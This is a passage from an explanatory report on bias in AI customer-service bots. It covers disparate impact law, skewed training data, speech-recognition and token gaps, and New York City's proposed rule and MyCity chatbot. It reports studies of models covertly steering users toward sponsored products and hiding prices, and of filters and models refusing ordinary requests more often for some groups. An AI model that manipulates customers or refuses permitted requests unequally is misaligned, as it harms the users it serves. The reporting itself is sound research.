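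Suppose 1,000 people ask a bot about flats, of whom 200 are Black, and 50 of the 1,000 hold housing vouchers. If 78% of those voucher holders are Black, as in Illinois as a whole, a bot that refuses all voucher holders will turn away 39 of the 200 Black renters (19.5%) and 11 of the 800 others (about 1.4%). Black renters are then about 14 times as likely to be refused. Yet 80.5% of Black renters are not refused, compared with 98.6% of the others, and the ratio of those two rates is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold used in hiring. Assessing a real case would require figures for the people who ask about these flats, who may differ from the state's voucher holders.

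A paired test that changed only the renter's name would miss the ban on vouchers, but one that mentioned a voucher in only one of the two messages would detect it. The second test still wouldn't show the ban's racial effect, which appears only in data about who holds vouchers.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had regulations since 2013 that allow disparate impact claims and set out a burden-shifting test for them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). In outline, the renter first shows that a specific policy causes a discriminatory effect. The landlord can then argue that the policy serves a substantial and legitimate interest, perhaps by pointing to the inspections and paperwork that vouchers involve. If the landlord succeeds, the renter can still win by showing that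 a less discriminatory policy would serve the same interest, perhaps one of having the bot pass voucher questions to a trained member of staff.

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact claims. In Executive Order 14281, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, according to *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* (Harrold, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. HUD has said it will give priority to intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026).

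In January 2026 HUD also proposed to delete its own disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. HUD (2026) argues mainly that the regulations presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, even if nobody had shown a discriminatory policy or motive. Supporters of the regulations reply that without disparate impact claims, a landlord could exclude a group through a neutral-looking rule as long as nobody could prove why the landlord had adopted it. The change was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman wrote *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026).

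People could still bring disparate impact claims if HUD deleted the regulations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and an agency can't overrule that decision. The Harbor case was a private lawsuit anyway. Illinois also directly prohibits discrimination by source of income, so a renter who relied on state law would need no racial statistics. Someone in Richardson's position in late 2026 could still sue, but she can probably expect less help from federal agencies than she could have in 2023.

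Newer bots may be harder to challenge in this way. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, which is easy when the policy is "no vouchers". If a language model merely gives vaguer answers to voucher holders, plaintiffs may have no written policy to identify.

### What the records leave out

A company's records can carry bias even if none of its rules are unfair. Bots draw on past chats, help pages and product reviews, which companies mostly built around their typical customers.

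Suppose the washing machine retailer trains its new bot on five years of chats between customers and human agents. The guarantee always offered a choice between a repair and a refund, but busy agents tended to mention the refund only to customers who pushed for it. The bot can learn this habit from the transcripts and offer a repair to a customer who asks politely what she can do, but a refund to one who quotes the terms and threatens to complain, even though the retailer's official policy prohibits treating them differently. If customers' confidence in complaining varies with their education or first language, their chance of being offered a refund will vary with it.

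The transcripts also leave out customers who never used the chat, such as those who phoned, went to a shop or gave up. The company can't learn from the transcripts what those people needed.

Another kind of gap occurs when help pages omit instructions for some customers. If the guarantee page tells customers to log in and upload a receipt, the bot will retrieve that passage even for a customer who paid cash in a shop and has no account. It will give her accurate instructions that she can't follow. A better language model would not solve this, because the company never wrote down what she should do.

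Average review scores can hide problems that affect a small group of customers. If 970 sighted customers give a washing machine an average of 4.7 stars, and 30 blind customers give it one star because they can't use its touchscreen, the overall average is (970 × 4.7 + 30 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 4.59. The 30 bad reviews lower the score by only about 0.1 stars. A bot that summarises the reviews as "customers find it easy to use" is right about 97% of reviewers, but a blind customer who relies on that answer may buy a machine they can't use.

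### Filters that remove dialect

The web pages from which the language model learned most of its English are also records. Developers filter these pages to remove pornography, abuse and junk, but a crude filter can also remove text written in a dialect.

The best-documented example is C4, a large collection of web text that Google researchers created in 2019. One of its filters deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the dialect of pages from their vocabulary and found that the filter deleted 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The filter therefore reduced the already small amount of African American English by about 38% relative to white-aligned English.

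The filter ignored context, so a single swear word was enough to delete a long, harmless page. Some of the deleted pages were no doubt offensive, and the comparison doesn't show that the filter was wrong in most cases. Losing 42% of the pages also doesn't make a model 42% worse at understanding the dialect, because a large model can learn a good deal from the rest.

Developers have since relied more on classifiers that score the quality of a whole page, but these can be biased too. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues recreated the kind of quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on American school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to papers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Both results concern old datasets and models. Leading developers now publish little about their filters,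 so it is unclear whether the 42% applies to current chatbots.

A retailer can easily bias its own training data by filtering it. If it deletes every chat that contains swearing before it trains a bot, it loses ordinary complaints such as "the bloody thing's died again" along with the abuse. The remaining chats come disproportionately from customers who write formally.

### Rewarding the customer who gives up

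Companies often judge a support bot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human agent. Each contained conversation saves staff time. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that the rate counts customers who give up as well as those whose problems the bot solved.

Suppose two bots each handle 1,000 conversations. The first solves 600 problems and passes the other 400 to staff, so its containment rate, the share of conversations not passed to staff, is 60%. The second solves 500, passes on 200 and frustrates the remaining 300 customers until they leave, so its rate is 80%. A manager who looks only at containment will choose the second bot, although it helps fewer people.

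This becomes a bias between customers when some groups give up more readily than others. Someone on a lunch break has less time to argue than someone with a free afternoon, and a caller whose accent the speech software keeps getting wrong has to correct its mistakes as well. Both may hang up without a refund. The dashboard records their calls as successes, so the bot's figures can improve as its service to these callers gets worse.

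The problem is probably worst in disputes over money. Brinsa reports that New York City cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's bots can do far more than those of 2023, but this doesn't remove the incentive, because a more capable bot can also be better at keeping customers away from staff if the company instructs it to.

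### Instructions to promote a product

A company can also put its interests directly into a bot's standing instructions. It might tell the bot to mention sponsored products first, to prefer the company's own brand or to steer customers away from a cheaper rival. Human sales staff have long received similar instructions, but a customer who expects this in a car showroom may not expect it from an assistant that offers to find "the best option for you".

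Current models often follow such instructions at the customer's expense. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most of the models put the company first in a range of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted the user's purchase 94% of the time. Qwen 3 Next hid prices that made the sponsored product look bad in 24% of cases. These figures come from different situations, so they don't rank the models. (Models may also vary their recommendations with a customer's apparent wealth when nobody has told them to, which is a separate problem.)

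A recommendation does harm mainly when customers don't see through it, and the evidence suggests that most don't. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were randomly selected to be treated as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who saw sponsored books through ordinary search placement. Choosing at random would give a rate of about 20%, so search placement had hardly any effect, while the chatbot roughly tripled the rate. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, their quality can't explain the difference.

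Most participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering their choices. Labelling books as "Sponsored" made no significant difference to what they chose, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% detected the persuasion. These results suggest that disclosure may not solve the problem. However, choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and people may check a suggestion more carefully when buying something expensive, such as a washing machine.

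A tester with access to the system can detect the effect of an instruction that applies to every customer by running the same question with and without it and comparing the recommendations. An outsider usually can't see the instruction and has to infer it from a pattern, such as the system recommending the shop's own brand far more often than its price and quality justify.

### New York City's proposed rule

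Regulators have begun to look at these incentives. On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service. It would cover any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The rule would therefore cover old phone menus as well as new chatbots, and it would apply to any company that does business in the city.

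New York City's proposed rules would make it a deceptive trade practice for a business not to tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. A business would also break the rules if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information. The city calls these "doom loops".

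According to Brinsa, the draft presumes that a business offering no route to a human is breaking the rule, but the business can try to prove otherwise, so not everyone has an absolute right to speak to a person. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose from seven alternatives, including a contact form and a message with a promised callback time. After shouting at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes, one member of the public had told the city that even a voicemail box would be enough.

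Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number is a useful check on the first because, in the example of the two bots, some of the 300 worn-out customers would come back the next day and be counted, although those who gave up for good would not. Only a breakdown by group would show whether most of the returning customers spoke a dialect or had a disability.

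Fines would start at $525 for a first violation, rise to $1,050 for a second and reach $3,500 for each one after that. Violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which could cost a large company much more than the fines. Under another clause, which applies well beyond customer service, a business accused of violating any law the department enforces could not use its reliance on a technology as a defense.

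The city already has some power over misleading bots. It has sued CarGurus, a site for comparing cars, alleging junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). But the department must complete a lengthy rulemaking process before it can act against practices that are "unconscionable" but not deceptive, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. This is one reason the new rule matters. The rule is not yet in force, and the public can comment on it until 18 December 2026.

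The rule would probably do more to curb endless menus than discriminatory policies. A leasing bot like the one Richardson described could comply by saying it was software, giving a prompt and relevant answer about vouchers, and letting the renter press 0 to reach an employee. If the landlord's policy hadn't changed, the employee would give her the same answer.

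## How does the design of the model put bias into answers?

Even if the retailer has fixed its rules and has good reason to trust the people who rate its bot's answers, the software can serve some customers worse, because each stage between the question and the reply handles some kinds of speech and writing better than others. Often this is because the training data contained a lot of one variety of a language and very little of another, but the company's own settings and instructions also contribute.

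### Mishearing the caller

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. If a caller says "my washer's packed in" and the transcript reads "my watch is packed in", the software has replaced one word and added another. The word error rate is two errors in four words, or 50%, although only the wrong noun does any harm.

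In the best-known comparison, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the acoustic models, which interpret sounds, rather than to unfamiliar vocabulary.

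Newer systems still make many more errors with some accents than with others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own tests. For each set, they compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (for Irish English) to 26 (for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*). It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to grow again. Because the comparison used the accent with the highest error rate, these gaps are larger than most callers with a minority accent would face. The developers of some systems also prioritized covering many languages over accuracy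 in English.

Developers' own tests help explain why the gaps last. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on these systems, and only 12 addressed a variety of accents at all. A developer would notice before release if a new system got worse at standard American English, but could easily miss a decline on other accents. For example, on one set of recordings of Nkore speakers, from Uganda, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than that of an OpenAI system released earlier.

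Both grammar and accent affect how accurately speech recognition systems transcribe a speaker. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five openly available systems on 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 African American speakers. When speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "my washer leaking", the systems made more errors across the whole utterance. When speakers shortened the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", the errors were mostly limited to that word. The two effects added up, but neither made the other worse. The finding about shortened words is less certain, because the software that identified them agreed with one human coder 64% of the time and with another only 41%.

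Some newer models skip the transcript and respond to the sound directly, which removes one source of error but lets the voice influence the reply. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), by Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, tested three such models with the same 40 questions in 12 synthetic voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six accents. The study measured how closely each reply matched the question in meaning. One small model, LFMAudio2-1.5B, scored 0.77 for the Eastern European woman's voice and 0.65 for the man's, while Qwen3-Omni treated the voices most evenly. Low-quality replies made up between 15% and 33% of the total, depending on the model and voice, but these differences were not statistically significant. The study also used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so a quirk of that voice could explain a difference. People who listened to some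 of the exchanges were more critical than the statistical results would suggest, and several objected that the software had asked a perfectly clear speaker to repeat the question in English.

### Paying more for the same words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers build the list of tokens from sample text, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while a word from a language that was rare in the sample is split into several tokens.

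*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says the same thing in every language. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer for GPT-4o, Amharic needed 6.8 times as many tokens as English, Yoruba 3.1 times and Hindi 1.5 times. Câmara founded a company that builds competing language models, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The ratio also depends on the subject of the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that help messages for beginner programmers needed 2.37 times as many tokens in Yoruba as in English and 1.56 times as many in Bengali, though the messages kept programming terms in English, which probably lowered the ratios.

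Companies usually pay for commercial models by the token, so they pay more to serve some customers than others. Models can also hold only a limited number of tokens. Roy and colleagues estimate that a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Yoruba text as would take about 54,000 tokens in English. Few support chats are that long, but companies often set lower limits to save money. If the retailer keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of a chat, a customer writing in Yoruba gets the equivalent of about 1,700 tokens in English. The bot will lose her purchase date sooner, and may then give the wrong answer about her guarantee.

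It is harder to say whether extra tokens make the model itself less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that, across 16 African languages, models were generally less accurate in languages with more tokens per word, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. Languages that break into many tokens also tend to have little training text, which could cause both the high token counts and the lower accuracy.

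### Missing the point of the question

An intent classifier gives each category a score and usually acts only if the top score passes a threshold. It might score "My washing machine has developed a fault" at 0.92 for "fault" but "my washer's packed in" at only 0.55. If the threshold is 0.6, the second customer gets a menu instead of an answer. The right category scored highest both times, so an engineer who checked only the top category would find no bias.

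There is less evidence for this stage than for speech. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), a study of German dialects, reports that earlier work often found gaps between standard and dialect wording, but that differences in sentence structure had only some effect. Those tests weren't run on customer helplines, where the categories may be easier or harder to tell apart.

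There is better evidence of bias in retrieval. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) took 4,999 health questions and used software to produce three African American English versions of each. They then had six retrievers search 112,165 doctors' replies for the right one. All six ranked the right reply lower for the dialect versions. Each search scored 1 if the right reply came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average score was 0.02 to 0.05 lower for the dialect versions. A drop of 0.05 is equivalent to the right reply slipping from first place to second for one question in ten.

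The software-written dialect contained some unnatural text, so these gaps are probably too large. The gaps were larger on real patients' questions, from 0.03 to 0.09, and were significant for five of the six retrievers. However, the two groups of patients had asked about different things. Translating the dialect questions into standard English before searching did not close the gap. Either the translation lost something, or the questions differed in more than their dialect.

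Tang and colleagues also found that retrievers slightly favour documents that share the asker's point of view. Questions with a left-wing slant brought up more left-leaning news articles than questions with a right-wing slant about the same story. A retriever searching a shop's documents might have a similar bias. If a customer asks "What does a repair cost now my guarantee's run out?", it may return the price list but rank the page that says her guarantee is still valid too low to reach the model.

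Informal writing can hurt retrieval even when it contains no dialect. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions to make them less formal, more polite, harder to read or less grammatical. The largest drop was for the informal versions. On one collection of search queries, a retriever's score fell by 40%, from about 0.25 to 0.15, and a newer retriever's fell by about 16%. Politeness generally did little harm. The informal versions were also much longer, with additions such as "I'm kinda curious!", so length may account for part of the drop. But customers pad their questions like this too, so the result is still relevant to a helpline.

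### What the company adds before the model answers

Even if a company's standing instructions seem neutral, they can create a bias that the model doesn't show without them. For example, the retailer might tell its bot, "If you are not sure what the customer means, refer them to the website." If the model's confidence is slightly lower for messages in dialect, this instruction makes it refer customers who write in dialect to the website much more often than other customers, instead of answering them.

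Some companies also tell the model about the customer. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters where this information appears. They gave six commercial models from 2024 a user's identity, either in the standing instructions or in the user's own message, and asked for descriptions of 50 social groups. In five of the six models, the user's identity affected how negative the descriptions were more when it was in the standing instructions. Models also changed how they ranked people in need of help. In one test about who should get an organ transplant, the instructions identified the user as Black, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in imitation dialect ("A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants") and ranked the patients in a different order.

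However, the comparison was not entirely fair. The standing instructions required the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", but the user's message did not. The models may have been following that instruction rather than responding to the position of the information. The practical lesson for a company is much the same, since a marketing team could easily write a similar instruction, such as "tailor your tone to the customer's background".

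Stored memory has a similar effect, but nobody at the company has to write anything. The system saves facts from earlier chats or from the customer's account and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, using questions whose right answers did not depend on who was asking. Adding user profiles significantly changed the results of 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Profiles of people with economic or social disadvantages changed more answers than profiles of wealthy, well-connected people did.

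Memory can also narrow the options a system offers a customer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 13 models and found that profiles and memories made the models agree too readily with users, reinforce existing preferences and bring up personal details for no reason. If the retailer's bot has stored a customer's past request for the cheapest repair, it might offer her only repairs from then on, even when she is entitled to a refund. Another customer with the same machine and no history would be told about both.

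### Defaulting to the commonest reading

At each step of a reply, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a procedure called decoding picks one. Its main setting is the temperature, T. Decoding raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore favours tokens that were already likely.

Suppose the retailer sells washing machines and also the small rings that seal taps, both of which people call washers. A customer writes, "I need a new washer." Of customers who write this, 60% mean the machine and 40% mean the ring, and the model assigns the two meanings the same probabilities. At temperature 1, it replies about the machine 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the share of replies about the machine rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / (0.36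 + 0.16) ≈ 69%. If decoding always takes the most likely option, the model replies about the machine every time.

| Setting | Correct for customers who mean the machine | Correct for customers who mean the ring | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| Always the likeliest option | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A lower temperature raises overall accuracy, so a company that looks only at the average has good reason to choose it. But only customers who mean the machine get more accurate answers. If most of the others are plumbers, the bot misunderstands plumbers every time, even when they ask again in the same words.

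Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of one option over another to the power 1/T, just as the training against a reward model described earlier raises them to the power 1/λ. When both apply, the exponents multiply. Training with λ = 0.2 turns a 60/40 preference into about 88/12, and a temperature of 0.5 then turns that into about 98/2.

The calculation is exact only if a single token separates the two readings. Decoding selects tokens rather than meanings, so it can pick the less common reading. Suppose the model splits its 60% for the machine equally between three opening words, and puts all 40% for the ring on one. Each machine word then gets only 20%, so the ring word is the most likely and the bot will always talk about the ring. A capable model can avoid the choice by asking which kind of washer the customer wants, or by checking what she bought last time.

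### Refusing some groups more often

A safety filter can treat the mention of a group as a sign of danger. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three widely available filters on sentences from the web. All three flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of the former and 21.5% of the latter. A cruder filter had already flagged something in each sentence, so the rates would be much lower for ordinary messages. The sentences about transgender people may also have been more explicit on average. But two human reviewers would have kept about 91% of the sentences in their sample that the three filters flagged, which suggests that most of the flags were unnecessary.

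A chatbot can refuse a request without a separate filter, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether the user's stated identity affects how often this happens. The study asked two models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender, in prompts where the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused.

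About 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. Some of the evasions look more like confusion over an unfinished sentence than caution. Still, the prompts differed by only one word, so the stated identity did affect whether the user got an answer. Refusals were rare when users wrote in African American English without stating an identity, so a test that changes only the dialect could miss the problem.

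*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found smaller gaps in refusal rates between groups. After adjusting for how toxic the prompts about each group were, it measured gaps of at most 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in Teuken, a European model. An average can hide strange individual cases, though. Given the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", Llama 3 declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory.

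### How the errors add up

Success rates multiply from stage to stage, as in the earlier seven-stage example, but the gap between groups need not be the same at each stage. Suppose speech recognition, retrieval and answer writing succeed 98%, 95% and 97% of the time for one group of callers, and 93%, 88% and 92% for another. The first group gets a good answer 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 90.3% of the time and the second 0.93 × 0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 75.3%. The largest gap at any stage is seven points, but the overall gap is 15 points, and the second group gets a bad answer about 2.5 times as often.

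A better language model would fix only part of this. Even if answer writing never failed for either group, the success rates would be 93.1% and 81.8%, a gap of about 11 points. Raising only the second group's retrieval to 95% would lift its overall rate to 81.3% and cut the gap to 9 points. In this example, the retailer would narrow the gap more by improving its search than by buying a perfect language model.

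Some evidence suggests that later stages often can't repair earlier mistakes. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tested systems that answered questions from Arabic and English documents. It measured each stage on the questions that the previous stage had got right, multiplied the scores, and got almost exactly the success rate of the whole system. The language model therefore rarely answered correctly when the search had failed. A model can sometimes answer a general question from what it learned in training, but it is unlikely to know one retailer's guarantee terms unless the search finds them.

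Cao and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on the same set of questions. Rewording the questions lowered performance by 22.5% with retrieval and by 10.8% without it. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, found that dialect wording lowered performance even when the agent had the right evidence. The study put as many dialect features into each message as linguists have recorded, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary messages.

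### Do larger or newer models solve the problem?

Some of these gaps are considerably smaller in larger and newer models. Câmara found that Hindi needed 5.4 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and 1.5 times as many with the 2024 one. On the African-language tests in *The Token Tax*, two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 15 and 23 points lower than they did in English, compared with 25 to 40 points lower for the other models. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that larger models were generally better at recognising English dialects and replying in them, though dialect grammar was still difficult. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that smaller and regional models often had larger refusal gaps than the leading ones.

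Other gaps have not followed this pattern. Larger or better-trained versions of the speech systems that Mojarad and Tang tested made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each dialect feature did not consistently shrink. (*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that leaving out "is" also caused problems for Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.) Cao and colleagues found that larger language models did not always handle reworded questions better. In Neumann and colleagues' tests, an identity in the standing instructions affected the larger model from each of the three companies more than the smaller one, perhaps because larger models follow instructions more closely, including bad ones.

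Whether a gap has shrunk can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose a new speech system cuts the word error rate from 35% to 10% for one group and from 19% to 4% for another. The gap falls from 16 points to 6, and both groups get much better service. But the first group used to have 1.8 times as many errors as the second, and now has 2.5 times as many. The difference in points is probably the better guide to how much trouble callers have, while the ratio shows which group improved more in proportion to its earlier error rate.

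Most of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small, so today's best models may well do better. But customers may not benefit if the company has connected a new language model to an old speech recogniser or search tool. Progress also seems to depend on what developers choose to work on. The tokenizer that greatly reduced the number of tokens needed for Hindi still used 6.8 times as many for Amharic as for English.

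## How does bias become a misleading answer?

A rater's preference or a weak search tool does harm only when it changes what a customer believes about her position. This can happen in at least five ways, all of which could occur at the retailer with the two-year guarantee.

### Five ways to mislead a customer

The system may misread the question and confidently answer a different one. Suppose a caller says her washer has packed in and asks if she is still covered. The software transcribes "washer" as "watch", finds the page about watches, and replies that the one-year guarantee has expired. If the reply mentions watches, she will correct the mistake. If the reply is only "Your guarantee has expired", it sounds like an answer to her question, and she may well hang up.

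A bot can also interpret a question correctly but give the rule that applies to most customers to someone who falls under an exception. For example, a tenant writes that her three-year-old machine has stopped working and asks whether the guarantee covers it. The bot replies that the guarantee lasts two years. That is true for most customers, but she got her machine through a social housing scheme that gives tenants a five-year guarantee.

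Sometimes the bot leaves out information that it gives to other customers. For example, when two customers report the same fault and ask what they can do, it may tell one about both the repair and the refund, but tell the other only about the repair.

A slanted recommendation is even harder to spot. For example, a shopper asks which machine would suit a family of five, and the bot names the retailer's own brand as "the best fit" without mentioning that it was instructed to recommend that brand.

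Finally, the bot may confirm a mistake that the customer brought with her. She asks what a repair costs "now my guarantee's run out", and it quotes a price, although her guarantee has ten months left. (Raters' preferences may encourage this kind of agreement, as described earlier.)

Real chatbots have made similar mistakes. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions to six AI search tools, and its experts marked the 228 replies. One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000. Following that advice could have broken the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the error.

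When asked about slow broadband, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI suggested that customers could leave any contract without a penalty, but only customers of providers that have signed a voluntary code have that right. A customer of any other provider who followed the advice could have faced an exit fee.

When the testers asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity showed the government's free tool alongside links to firms notorious for high fees. The links may reflect which firms are prominent on the web, so they don't prove a commercial slant. But answers can be slanted without a paying sponsor. In ProMarket, Amit Zac and Michal Gal describe an experiment in which chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, with no clear improvement in quality.

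Newer models have since replaced the ones that Which? tested, and these were general assistants rather than one company's helpline.

### How a bot can be 95% accurate and fail the same people every time

Suppose 1,000 customers ask whether the guarantee covers a three-year-old machine, and 50 of them are tenants with the five-year guarantee. A bot that always gives the general rule answers 950 customers correctly and is 95% accurate, but it misleads all 50 tenants.

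A company that picks its bot by accuracy may prefer this one to a bot that tries to recognise the exception. Suppose a second bot gives the right answer to 45 of the 50 tenants, but wrongly promises the longer guarantee to 57 of the other 950 customers. It is right 45 + 893 = 938 times, or 93.8%, compared with 95% for the first bot. The second bot isn't obviously better, since it misleads 62 people instead of 50, but most of its errors may be less serious. A wrong promise might cost the retailer a wasted engineer's visit, whereas a wrong denial might cost a tenant the price of a new machine. The retailer could avoid most errors of both kinds by having the bot ask where the machine came from.

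The problem gets worse if the same people keep falling under exceptions. Suppose the company has 20 rules, each with an exception for 5% of customers, and every customer asks about all 20. A bot that ignores the exceptions is 95% accurate however they are distributed. If the exceptions fall on people at random, each customer gets one wrong answer on average. If they always fall on the same 5% of customers, those customers get 20 wrong answers each and everybody else gets none.

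Exceptions probably cluster to some extent. Someone without a bank account is more likely to pay cash and less likely to have an online account with a stored receipt. Each of these can mean the standard instructions don't apply to her.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and was supposed to offer trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, journalists tested it for The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, which HackerNoon republished in 2026.

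When asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers or other rental assistance, the bot said no. New York landlords may not reject tenants because of their source of income, except in some small buildings where the owners or their families live. The bot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It also said a restaurant could refuse cash, although the city had passed a law against this in 2020 to protect people without bank accounts. It made similar errors in other languages.

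One reporter got the right answer about vouchers from the bot, but when ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. If the bot were right even a quarter of the time, it would give ten wrong answers in a row only about 6% of the time, so the correct answer was probably a fluke. The Markup didn't publish an overall error rate, and the city maintained that the bot had given thousands of people accurate answers.

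Following the bot's advice would have hurt voucher holders, tipped workers and people who rely on cash, even though, as far as anyone knows, the bot did not treat any group of users worse than another. These people could have been harmed without using the bot themselves. A renter, for example, would have lost a flat if the landlord had believed the bot's advice and acted on it. A test that compares answers between users can't detect this kind of harm, because the people at risk are not the ones asking the questions. The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the advice.

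The cause is still unclear. The correct rule was available on the city's own website, which explained that this form of discrimination had been illegal since 2008, according to Quartz. The New York City Department of Social Services' leaflet *Source of Income Discrimination* (2024), revised in the same month as the tests, also lists Section 8 as a source of income. But there is no public record of whether the bot's search covered those pages, whether it retrieved them, or whether the model failed to use them. Microsoft declined to answer questions about its role.

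The bot may have fallen back on the general American rule. Federal law does not usually require private landlords to accept vouchers, but New York does. If so, the bot failed in the same way as the one that misled the tenants. This doesn't explain why it also suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules prohibit. Alternatively, the bot may have told business owners what they wanted to hear. Most of the published errors did favour the business, but this is weak evidence, because the journalists were looking for advice to break the law, and such advice to a business will nearly always favour it.

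The city kept the bot online and added clearer warnings to its page, telling users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. But when the journalists asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take.

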